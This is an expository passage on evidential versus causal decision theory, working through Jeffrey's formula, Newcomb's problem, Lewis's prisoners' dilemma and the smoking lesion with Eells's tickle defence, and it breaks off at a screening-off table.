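# Evidential decision theory and the correlation between an agent's choices and predictions of them

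## What evidential decision theory tells an agent to do

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice. It ranks an agent's options by how good the news would be that she had taken them, and recommends the highest-ranked one. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks options by their expected effects. The two rankings usually agree, since an act is usually good news because of the good it does. They can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The example philosophers have argued over most is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a box, or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

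### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts as propositions, so choosing an act means making a sentence such as "I bring red wine" true. An agent ranks these sentences by preference alongside sentences about things nobody chooses. Jeffrey points out in his later chapter *Decision* that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing she can't affect the weather.

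The theory uses an agent's probabilities and utilities. Her probability for a proposition is her degree of confidence in it, and her utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it. The theory combines the two in expected utilities. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, introduces the idea of an expectation with a baseball example. Someone who is 30% confident that a batter will get one hit tonight, 20% confident of two and 50% confident of three has an expectation of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.2 hits. This is an average of the possible numbers of hits, weighted by their probabilities, so it need not be a number of hits the batter could actually get. An expected utility is the same kind of average, with utilities in place of hits.

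The probabilities that Jeffrey put into the average are conditional ones. The probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is P(S and A) divided by P(A), so long as P(A) is above zero. Of all the possibilities in which the agent does A, it measures the share in which S also holds. The value of an act under EDT is then a sum over states:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S and A)

In an example from Jeffrey, retold by Titelbaum, a dinner guest must bring white or red wine without knowing whether the host will serve chicken or beef. White is worth 1 to him with chicken and −1 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. He is 75% confident that his host will choose the meat to suit the wine. The expected value of bringing white is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and that of bringing red is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so he should bring red.

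Leonard Savage's earlier theory, from 1954, weighted each outcome by the unconditional probability of the state, not its probability given the act. This works only if the states do not depend on the acts, as an example in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student values passing an exam at 5 if she has not studied and 1 if she has, and failing at −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. Whether she passes or fails, she does better by not having studied, so Savage's formula recommends not studying, whatever probability she assigns to passing. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. Jeffrey's formula uses these conditional probabilities, and gives studying 0.1 and not studying −0.6. It also gives the same total however she divides up the states, provided that each state together with the act settles everything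 she cares about, so she does not have to find a set of states that her act does not affect.

Philosophers call V(A) the *news value* of A because it measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. Titelbaum uses the formula to work out whether he would be glad to hear that an injured player he follows will play tonight. He has no control over whether the player plays, but the calculation has the same form as one about his own acts. The formula does not distinguish an agent's acts from other events, and critics of EDT regard this as its central defect.

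### The causal formula

CDT repairs the supposed defect by sorting the facts before it averages over them. Causal theorists have written the theory in several ways; the version that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use has the advantage that both theories fit one template. Let K stand for a full description of the relevant factors that the act cannot influence, such as the past, and let C stand for the factors that it can. Then:

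EDT: V(A) = Σ over K of P(K | A) × [Σ over C of P(C | K and A) × u(K, C and A)]

CDT: U(A) = Σ over K of P(K) × [Σ over C of P(C | K and A) × u(K, C and A)]

The part in square brackets is the same for both theories. It measures what the act can be expected to do once the background is fixed, so EDT does take effects into account. The theories differ in how they weight each background. EDT uses the background's probability given the act, while CDT uses its unconditional probability. The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, in 1978 they reserved "value" (V) for an act's auspiciousness and "utility" (U) for its efficacy.

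EDT evaluates an act by supposing that one learns one did it, and CDT by supposing that one brings it about. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference with an expensive watch. If a woman who has no idea how much money she has learns that she owns a Rolex, she should become more confident that she is rich, because most people who buy one are rich. If she instead imagines bringing it about that she owns one, she should think herself poorer by the price.

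### A drink that is only a sign

Titelbaum has a case with no predictor in it. A man at a bar wonders whether to order a third appletini. He believes that people with addictive personalities are more likely to order a third, and also more likely to end up as smokers, which he dreads. His personality is already fixed, and the drink will do nothing to make him smoke. These are his utilities:

| | Becomes a smoker | Does not |
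|---|---|---|
| Orders the third drink | −99 | 1 |
| Stops at two | −100 | 0 |

Titelbaum does not specify the probabilities, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the man is 20% confident that he has an addictive personality. He thinks people with addictive personalities order the third drink with probability 0.6 and become smokers with probability 0.5, while for other people both probabilities are 0.1. Ordering then raises his probability of having an addictive personality from 0.2 to 0.6, and stopping lowers it to 0.1. His probability of becoming a smoker is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 given that he orders, and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14 given that he stops. Before he supposes that he does either, it is 0.18.

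Under EDT, ordering is worth 0.34 × (−99) + 0.66 × 1 = −33 and stopping is worth 0.14 × (−100) = −14, so he should stop. CDT uses 0.18 as the probability of smoking in both rows, because the drink has no influence on whether he will smoke. Ordering is then worth 0.18 × (−99) + 0.82 × 1 = −17 and stopping is worth 0.18 × (−100) = −18, so he should order.

CDT favors ordering the drink by 1, which is the value of the pleasure it gives. EDT favors not ordering by 19. The probability that the man smokes is 0.20 higher if he orders, and smoking has a disutility of 100, so EDT weighs an expected loss of 20 against the pleasure of 1. EDT's advice therefore depends on how strong the correlation is compared with what the man has to give up. It would switch to ordering if the difference in probability fell below 0.01.

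Titelbaum thinks EDT plainly gets this wrong, since abstaining doesn't change the man's personality. Defenders of EDT have mostly replied that a drinker who can feel his own craving would learn nothing more from what he orders. Either way, EDT's recommendation depends on what the man believes when he chooses.

### Correlation as a feature of belief

In the sense relevant to EDT, two propositions are correlated when learning one would raise the agent's probability for the other. Equivalently, her probability for both together exceeds the product of her probabilities for each. If learning one would lower her probability for the other, they are negatively correlated. The definition does not mention causes, and it is symmetric, so if smoking is evidence of the drink, the drink is evidence of smoking.

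The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on CDT gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. To put numbers on it, suppose an observer thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Her probability for heads on the next toss is 0.75. After one toss lands heads, she should be two-thirds confident that the coin is two-headed, and her probability for another head rises to about 0.83, even though the first toss didn't affect the second. A friend watching the same coin knows that it is fair, so his probability for heads stays at 0.5 after the first toss. The tosses are therefore correlated given what the observer knows, but not given what her friend knows.

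EDT can give different advice to two people in the same physical situation, or to one person before and after she learns something, because it uses the agent's own conditional probabilities. Statistics about other people matter only if they affect what she believes about her own case. Suppose a survey finds that people who order a third drink often become smokers. If she knows something about herself that sets her apart from the people surveyed, her probability of becoming a smoker given that she orders a third drink may differ from the survey's figure.

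The friend's knowledge of the coin is an example of *screening off*. A known fact screens off two things from each other when, given that fact, neither is evidence about the other. The term is part of Hans Reichenbach's 1956 account of common causes. In that account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, an earlier event C makes two later events more likely, and the two are uncorrelated given either C or its absence.

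Jeffrey worked through a case of this kind in *Decision*. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that smoking is harmless and that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smoking is in fact harmful, but the hypothesis makes a simple model. In the example, a smoker who accepts the hypothesis is 30% confident that she has the bad version of the gene. She thinks carriers of the bad version go on smoking with probability 0.9 and carriers of the good version with probability 0.5. The probability of cancer is 0.2 with the bad version and 0.01 with the good one, whether or not the person smokes.

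While she is ignorant of her gene, continuing is bad news:

- P(continues) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62
- P(cancer | continues) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.093
- P(cancer | quits) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) ÷ 0.38 = 0.025

If she learns that she has the bad version, her probability of cancer becomes 0.2 whether she continues or quits. If she learns that she has the good version, it becomes 0.01 either way. The correlation disappears, although the causes have not changed. With the utilities Jeffrey chose, quitting beats continuing by 1.8 before she learns which version she has. Once she knows, continuing beats quitting by 4.2 or 4.96, depending on the version.

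### Act, policy, disposition and prediction

When someone has predicted an agent's choice, the act is also evidence about the prediction. Act, policy, disposition and prediction are then easy to confuse, though decision theories treat them differently. Suppose a woman sees a grey sky and leaves her umbrella at home. Her *act* is leaving it, which is what she does on this one occasion, after learning whatever she has learned. A *policy* is a plan for every observation she might have made, such as "take it if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it". It can also assign probabilities, such as a one-half chance of taking it when the sky is grey. Her *disposition* is the standing fact about her, perhaps a careless streak, that determines or influences what she would do. The *prediction* is what her neighbour concluded last night about whether she would take the umbrella this morning.

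An agent's disposition exists before she acts, and others can detect it. A policy is an abstract plan that she can evaluate whether or not she is disposed to follow it. A causal decision theorist can consistently grant that an agent benefits from having a certain disposition, because predictors reward it, and still hold that the act it leads to is a mistake.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw these relations as diagrams in which an arrow means direct causal influence. In their simplest diagram for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to both her act and the prediction. The act and the prediction each have an arrow to her payoff, but no arrow connects them to each other.

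EDT *conditions* on the act, which means that it treats the act as a discovered fact. Inference then runs backwards from the act to the disposition and forwards again to the prediction and the payoff. CDT *intervenes* on the act: it considers the act as if something from outside had set it, and so deletes the arrow from disposition to act. With that arrow gone, the act carries no information about the prediction. (Functional decision theory, a much later proposal, intervenes further back, on the rule that produces the act.)

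The strength of the correlation depends on how reliably the agent acts on her disposition and how reliably the predictor reads it. Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to lean towards A or away from it. People act as they lean with probability 0.9, and the predictor reads a person's leaning correctly with probability 0.9 and predicts accordingly. If she does A, the probability that the predictor predicted A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she does not, it is 0.18. The difference between these probabilities, the *prediction difference*, is 0.64, compared with 0.8 if either link were perfect. It would be zero if the predictor tossed a fair coin. It would also be zero if the agent were certain which way she leaned. If she knew that she leaned towards A, for example, the probability that the predictor predicted A would be 0.9 whatever she went on to do.

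### When the two theories must agree

The two formulas differ only in that EDT weights each background factor K by P(K | A), while CDT weights it by P(K). If these probabilities are equal for every available act and every K that bears on what the agent values, the sums match term by term and EDT and CDT cannot disagree. In causal terms, the act must produce every correlation between itself and what the agent values. The student's exam meets this condition if students who study pass more often only because they study. If those students also tended to be conscientious, and this helped them on the exam in ways other than through studying, her decision to study would also be evidence that she is conscientious, and EDT would count that evidence in favor of studying.

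Jeffrey described the same contrast in terms of screening off. In an ordinary problem, the agent's disposition influences the outcome only through her act, so the act screens off the disposition from the outcome and she can leave her disposition out of the calculation. In a problem like the smoker's, the gene screens off the act from the outcome. He also thought that the two kinds of problem would look different to the agent as her probability of doing A changed during deliberation. If she thinks the act causes the outcome, her probability of the outcome given the act stays constant. But the smoker's probability of cancer given that she continues smoking rises from 0.093 towards 0.2 as she becomes surer that she has the bad gene.

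EDT and CDT agree whenever P(K | A) equals P(K), and they often agree when it doesn't. Suppose the man's probability of becoming a smoker were only half a percentage point higher given that he orders the third appletini than given that he stops. This bad news would lower the value of ordering by 0.5, less than the 1 that the pleasure adds, so EDT and CDT would both recommend ordering.

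## Newcomb's problem and the argument over counting the correlation, 1969 to 1981

The correlation in Newcomb's problem depends on a prediction, rather than on personality as it does for the man with the third appletini, and EDT and CDT disagree by hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party.

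Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described an agent who has enormous confidence in a being's predictions. As far as she knows, the being has never been wrong about her choices, and it has often been right about other people in the situation she now faces. She is presented with two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). If the being predicted that she would take only the second box, it put the million there. If it predicted that she would take both, or that she would choose at random, such as by flipping a coin, it left the second box empty. She knows all of this, and she chooses after the being has finished.

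Nozick remarked in 1969 that people divide almost evenly over what to do. Readers of *Scientific American* leaned towards one box when Martin Gardner presented the problem in his column in 1973. His follow-up the next year, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, included Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine of these readers favored one box, 37 favored two, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the conditions of the problem.

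### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the agent values money in proportion to its amount, and is 99% confident that the prediction is right whichever option she takes. Then:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- V(two boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box by a wide margin. To find where the advice changes, let p be the probability that the being predicted one-boxing if she one-boxes, and let q be the probability that it predicted two-boxing if she two-boxes. A one-boxer gets the million with probability p. A two-boxer gets the thousand for certain, and gets the million as well if the being was wrong about her, which has probability 1 − q. So:

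- V(one box) = p × $1,000,000
- V(two boxes) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The first exceeds the second when

p + q − 1 > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

The left-hand side is the prediction difference. The probability that the being predicted one-boxing is p if the agent one-boxes and 1 − q if she does not, so the difference is p + q − 1. If the being is equally accurate about both acts, then p = q and the condition becomes 2p − 1 > 0.001, so the break-even accuracy is 50.05%.

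| Accuracy on both acts | V(one box) | V(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The two accuracies matter only through their sum. A being that was right about 60% of one-boxers and only half of two-boxers would have a prediction difference of 0.1, a hundred times what EDT requires. (One that predicted one-boxing for everybody would be right about every one-boxer and still have a difference of zero.)

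Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated the break-even accuracy of 0.5005 and saw no further problem. Nozick pointed out that this figure depends on valuing money in proportion to its amount. If the thousand were worth a tenth as much to the agent as the million, the prediction difference would have to exceed 0.1, and the break-even accuracy would be 0.55. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers simply value money differently. Nozick replied that two people can choose differently here even if they agree on every ordinary gamble, and such gambles are how one would measure the value they put on money.

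### The case for counting the correlation

EDT treats the act as evidence about a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but give a short argument for treating the act this way. Someone who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act A should consider only the possible worlds in which she performs A. Within those worlds, a background fact K has probability P(K | A), so she should weight K by P(K | A).

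Suppose the agent is undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each option, and the being is 99% accurate. We can represent her uncertainty as 200 equally likely possibilities. In 100 of them she takes one box, and the million is there in 99. In the other 100 she takes both, and the million is there in one. The million is therefore there in half of all the possibilities, so CDT uses a probability of 0.5 for both acts, and values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. But in 99 of the 100 possibilities in which she takes both boxes, she gets only $1,000. CDT reaches $501,000 by counting all 100 possibilities in which the million is there, although she takes only one box in 99 of them.

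The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds two considerations in favor of EDT. In Jeffrey's theory, the expected utility of an act equals the desirability of the proposition that one performs it. A causal theorist therefore has to hold that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two options, which sounds odd. EDT also does not need the concept of a cause, which philosophers have found hard to define and which Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from their vocabulary.

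The evidence for the correlation can also come from the chooser's own past choices. Leslie (1991) imagines someone who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, a message in the opaque box has correctly named his choice. Under CDT, he should still take both boxes next time.

### The case from dominance

The opposing argument needs no estimate of the being's accuracy. The second box is either full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change it:

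| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it *dominates* one-boxing. CDT also favors two-boxing. If c is her unconditional probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever c is.

To illustrate the argument for taking both boxes, Nozick made the back of the second box transparent, so that somebody on the other side has been looking into it for a week. The textbook chapter turns this observer into the agent's friend, who knows what the box contains and will signal which option is better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent already knows this, so she can follow the advice without waiting for the signal, or without having such a friend at all.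 An uncertain agent usually can't know what a fully informed adviser would recommend, but here she can, and EDT instead recommends taking only the second box.

Dominance reasoning sometimes fails, as it did for the student with an exam, because studying made passing more likely. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought it failed in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. They said that the probability of a full box depends on the act, so dominance does not apply and the agent should use conditional probabilities. Nozick had stated and rejected this rule in his original essay.

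He rejected it because of a case about a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes people in their middle thirties, and if S was his father, the man will die of it too. The gene for the disease, which T did not carry, also produces a tendency towards scholarly behavior. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic however long he lives. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father, but it can't change who his father was. Nozick thought everyone would find it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should therefore play baseball. He concluded that dominance fails only when the act influences the state, as studying influences an exam result, and that in Newcomb's problem one should take both boxes.

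He was careful about how much the example could prove. Whatever makes one case clear and another difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from a parallel case has to explain why one seems harder. He thought the letter-writers on the other side had the same obligation. One of them had called Newcomb's problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. In that game the human's choice would cause the contents of the box, and the dispute is about whether it matters that the choice has no such influence in Newcomb's problem.

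### Putting causes into the formula

Dominance settles which act CDT favors in Newcomb's problem, but most decisions have no dominant option, and a causal theorist needs a general formula for them. In May 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed one to his colleague David Lewis. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, replaces the conditional probability of an outcome with the probability of a conditional sentence:

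U(A) = Σ P(if I were to do A, S would result) × u(S)

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed this idea into the first detailed version of causal decision theory. They start by observing that someone weighing a major decision asks what would happen if she performed each act. Her answers are *counterfactuals*, sentences of the form "if I were to do A, then C would happen".

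In Newcomb's problem the agent's choice has no influence on what is in the second box. "If I were to take one box, I would find a million in the second" is therefore true if the million is there now and false if it is not, and the same is true of "If I were to take both boxes, I would find a million in the second." Since both sentences have the same probability as the million being there, the formula gives two-boxing an advantage of $1,000, and maximizing expected utility no longer conflicts with following dominance.

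Stalnaker noticed that the formula also handles correlations that are only partly causal. He described a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose, for example, that on either hypothesis cancer is ten percentage points more likely given that he smokes. EDT counts all ten points against smoking, while Stalnaker's formula counts five, because smoking would make no difference if the genetic hypothesis were true.

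The formula recommends two-boxing only if one holds the past fixed when evaluating the counterfactuals, and the philosopher Terence Horgan challenged that condition in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). On the usual account, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in the possible world that is most similar to the actual one among those where A holds. Similarity is vague, so one can give priority either to keeping the past as it is or to keeping the prediction correct. Horgan defended one-boxing on the second reading. If the agent were to take one box, the being would have predicted it, and she would get the million. If she were to take both, the being would have predicted that, and she would get $1,000. Such counterfactuals *backtrack*, meaning that they run from a supposed act to a difference in its past. At 99% accuracy each has a probability of 0.99, and the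 causal theorist's own formula then gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

Horgan prefers this reading because the agent is almost certain that the prediction is correct. Whichever act she performs, the being will very probably have foreseen it, so worlds in which it was wrong are a poor guide to what she will get. A two-boxer can agree that the prediction is almost certainly correct and still reject this reading. The being's reliability is evidence of what will follow each act, but the two-boxer wants to know what each act would change, and for that purpose she holds the past fixed. The disagreement over whether to count the correlation thus becomes one over which counterfactuals to use in deliberation.

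Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, reports that philosophers often think the agent should take one box if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and both if it does not. John Martin Fischer had argued that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance, but Carlson disagrees. According to Elga (2019), in *Newcomb University*, Horgan later preferred an argument for one-boxing that does not use these counterfactuals.

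### A prisoner's dilemma with a similar partner

Some philosophers refused to draw conclusions from a story about a nearly infallible predictor. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they already knew the problem as the prisoners' dilemma. In his version, two separated prisoners each see a transparent box containing $1,000, which they may take or leave. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his thousand. If both take the thousand, they get $1,000 each, and if both leave it, they get $1,000,000 each. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

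One prisoner's situation has three features. He can take a thousand dollars or leave it. He may also get a million, but he can't influence whether he does. And he gets the million if and only if his partner leaves the thousand. Newcomb's problem shares the first two features and differs in the third, where the million depends on a prediction that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis removed the difference in stages:

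1. The prediction does not have to come before the choice. An early prediction is only one way of ensuring that the agent can't affect it.
2. Nobody has to believe the prediction, or even make one. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose result *could* support a prediction, such as the output of a computer wired to the machine that pays out.
3. A good process of this kind is simulation: build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of his situation, and see whether it takes the thousand.
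4. The replica can be a poor one. Another human being in the same situation will do, and the other prisoner is such a person.

The fourth stage relies on the low threshold. Lewis writes r for the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and shows that EDT and CDT disagree whenever the average of p and q exceeds (1 + r)/2. This is the condition p + q − 1 > r, rearranged. If a prisoner thinks his partner will match his choice with probability 0.51, the expected value under EDT is $510,000 for leaving the thousand and $491,000 for taking it.

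The required similarity is higher with ordinary prison terms. In the textbook chapter's example, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight years. A prisoner who is 80% confident that his partner will choose as he does expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if he confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if he stays silent. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing because it shortens his sentence whatever his partner does. The two expectations are equal when the probability of a match is two-thirds, and below that EDT would also recommend confessing.

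Lewis called prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", and thought this answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to matter. But prisoner's dilemmas could be common without EDT and CDT often disagreeing about them. As Lewis says in a note, the two theories agree if the partners are too unlike each other or the temptation is too large.

The equivalence does not favor either theory. Lewis would take the thousand however similar the partners were, because his partner's choice is settled independently of his own. Others find it obvious that two people who are sure to choose alike should cooperate, and for them the equivalence is an argument for taking one box. In Lewis's view, prisoners who cooperate agree with one-boxers, and prisoners who take the thousand agree with two-boxers.

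### The charge of managing the news

Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, sums up the thought behind EDT as "You make the news, so make the news you like best." He objects that seeking good news can get in the way of seeking good results.

His example leaves out the predictor. Someone can accept a small good or decline it. She may also suffer a great evil, which she is convinced is entirely outside her control. Some earlier condition, if it obtains, makes her more likely both to accept the good and to suffer the evil. Let the good be worth g and let the evil cost e. Then:

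- V(accept) = g − e × P(evil | accept)
- V(decline) = −e × P(evil | decline)

EDT recommends declining when P(evil | accept) − P(evil | decline) is greater than g/e. If the small good g is the $1,000 and the great evil e is missing the $1,000,000, the threshold is again 0.001. EDT also recommends declining the appletini, since the difference in probability is 0.20 and g/e is only 1/100.

In Lewis's view, someone who declines only shields herself from bad news. If the earlier condition obtains, she can't remove it by acting as people without it tend to act. Nor does she gain peace of mind, because Lewis stipulates that dismay at the news carries no weight of its own. He calls declining "useless" and compares it to an ostrich's behavior, as Stalnaker had in his letter. He writes that a theory that recommends it "stands refuted". Lewis put the objection in this general form so that nobody could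 dismiss it as a reaction to a far-fetched example. The more ordinary cases are also the ones in which an agent might detect the earlier condition in herself before acting, and defenders of EDT soon argued that detecting it would remove the correlation.

EDT doesn't tell people to deceive themselves, though the phrase "managing the news" can suggest that it does. If a pill made anyone who swallowed it believe that everything is wonderful, EDT would evaluate taking it by the agent's present beliefs about how the world is if she takes it, and by those beliefs the world is no better. Isaacs and Levinstein grant this point, which they credit to Arif Ahmed. They also deny that recommending one box is enough to show that EDT manages the news, because functional decision theory recommends it too, on the unrelated ground that the agent's decision procedure influences the prediction.

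They think a case of their own does show a fault in EDT. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their captive if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, red for tails and green for heads, which matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will decide the same way every time he sees red. He now sees red. If he does not pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it in a round he has forgotten, so his probability of torture is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore tells him to pay, although paying affects only what the light indicates. CDT and functional decision theory both tell him not to pay.

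This is closer to what Lewis described than Newcomb's problem is, because the captive pays to spoil a signal. But the calculation depends on a disputed view about how people should update their beliefs when they don't know which round they are in. Isaacs and Levinstein show that on one rival view, the probability of torture does not fall when he pays.

A different response accepts that agents may manage some news. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* argues that agents who follow EDT manage the wrong kind, because EDT does not separate good news about what nature has already provided from other good news that an act can bring.

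### What each side assumes

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on every probability in the problem. Nozick explained that someone who accepts the dominance argument takes both boxes even though she expects to leave with $1,000. He was correcting some of Gardner's correspondents, who thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the being. Stalnaker observed that a two-boxer should, after choosing, be willing to bet that the second box is empty. She sees no reason to regret her choice, because taking one box would have changed the fair odds but not the contents.

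Lewis located the difference in the kind of conditional sentence that moves each side. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), says that one-boxers rely on *indicative* conditionals, such as "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers rely on counterfactuals that do not backtrack, such as "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". A barometer shows how the two kinds can come apart. "If the needle is falling, a storm is on its way" may be a sound prediction even though pushing the needle down would not bring a storm. The one-boxer assumes that a choice can properly be guided by the first kind of sentence. The two-boxer assumes that only the second kind bears on what to do. (One-boxers also point to their winnings, but Lewis thought this left the two sides at a standoff.)

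Both assumptions look strange to people who don't share them. The paper *Two-boxing is irrational* asks what a two-boxer is aiming at once she has decided to take both boxes. She can't be aiming at a million, because she doesn't expect to get it. The paper argues that her only aim is to get more than she would have got by taking one box, and that this aim can't justify her choice. A two-boxer would answer that the whole point of choosing is to do better than she otherwise would have done. The one-boxer has to explain why he should turn down $1,000 when he knows that his friend behind the transparent box would tell him to take it.

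Elga's *Newcomb University*, a short play about two professors, shows how easily a retelling of Newcomb's problem can shift sympathy from one side to the other. The first professor works in a building whose electrical outlets predict whether each passer-by will touch them. If an outlet predicted a touch, it shocks the person who touches it and gives a slightly worse shock to the person who doesn't. If it predicted no touch, it plays a pleasant melody when touched and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better in either case, so the professor, a causal theorist, touches every outlet he passes. He gets a shock each time, while visitors who don't touch the outlets are unharmed.

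The second professor, an evidential theorist, prepares to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. Last week a device predicted whether the professor would do this, and if it predicted that she would not, it gave the visitor twenty shocks that same week. Given that the professor gives the shock, the visitor's total is probably one shock, and given that she refrains, it is probably twenty. The visitor remembers whether she was shocked last week, and she begs the professor not to shock her.

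Most people's first reaction is that both professors are being absurd. But apart from the details of the story they face the same problem, and if a theory implies that one of them is wrong, it should imply that the other is right. Elga suspects that these details influence people's intuitions. For example, the outlets look ordinary, and a reader may not fully believe that they predict anything. He concludes that defenders of either theory need to explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting, as well as give an attractive argument for their own.

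## Whether self-knowledge removes the correlation, 1977 to 1991

The reply that an agent can detect the condition behind her own choice depends on her knowing her reasons for acting, as people who act for reasons usually do. If this knowledge removes the correlation before she acts, the same choice about smoking is rational under EDT and CDT, and perhaps the same is true of Newcomb's problem.

### The smoking lesion

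The dispute centered on a case that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives it the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent can't observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

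CDT recommends smoking, since smoking does no harm. EDT recommends refraining if the agent takes her conditional probabilities directly from statistics about smokers, an approach critics call "naive" EDT. Her probability of cancer given an act is 0.01 + 0.98 × P(lesion | act). Refraining therefore has the higher expected utility whenever smoking raises her probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.00102.

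Gibbard and Harper had argued that the smoking case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with two-boxing corresponding to smoking and the empty box to death from cancer. They concluded that a rational agent either takes both boxes and smokes, or takes one box and doesn't smoke. The smoking case counts against EDT because many people who are unsure how many boxes to take feel sure that the agent should smoke.

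### Eells's tickle defence

Ellery Eells developed a reply, known as the tickle defense, between 1981 and 1984. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an example. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. A craving for cigarettes could play the same role in the lesion case.

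Convenient tickles are not always available, but Eells thought that a rational agent can always use her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires instead. Philosophers call a full description of these a *metatickle*. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) sets out the argument in probabilities. Let C be the common cause (here the lesion), A the act of smoking, and T the metatickle.

1. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so the lesion can affect her act only by affecting them. Given T, the lesion makes no difference to whether she smokes: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
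2. She knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and T drops out: P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion. It is now evidence of neither, and EDT recommends smoking for the pleasure.

A hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half of whom have the lesion, illustrates the screening. Ninety percent of the people with the lesion have a strong taste for smoking, as do 10% of the others. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the taste smoke, and 20% of people without it smoke.

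| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Refrainers | Refrainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| No strong taste | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
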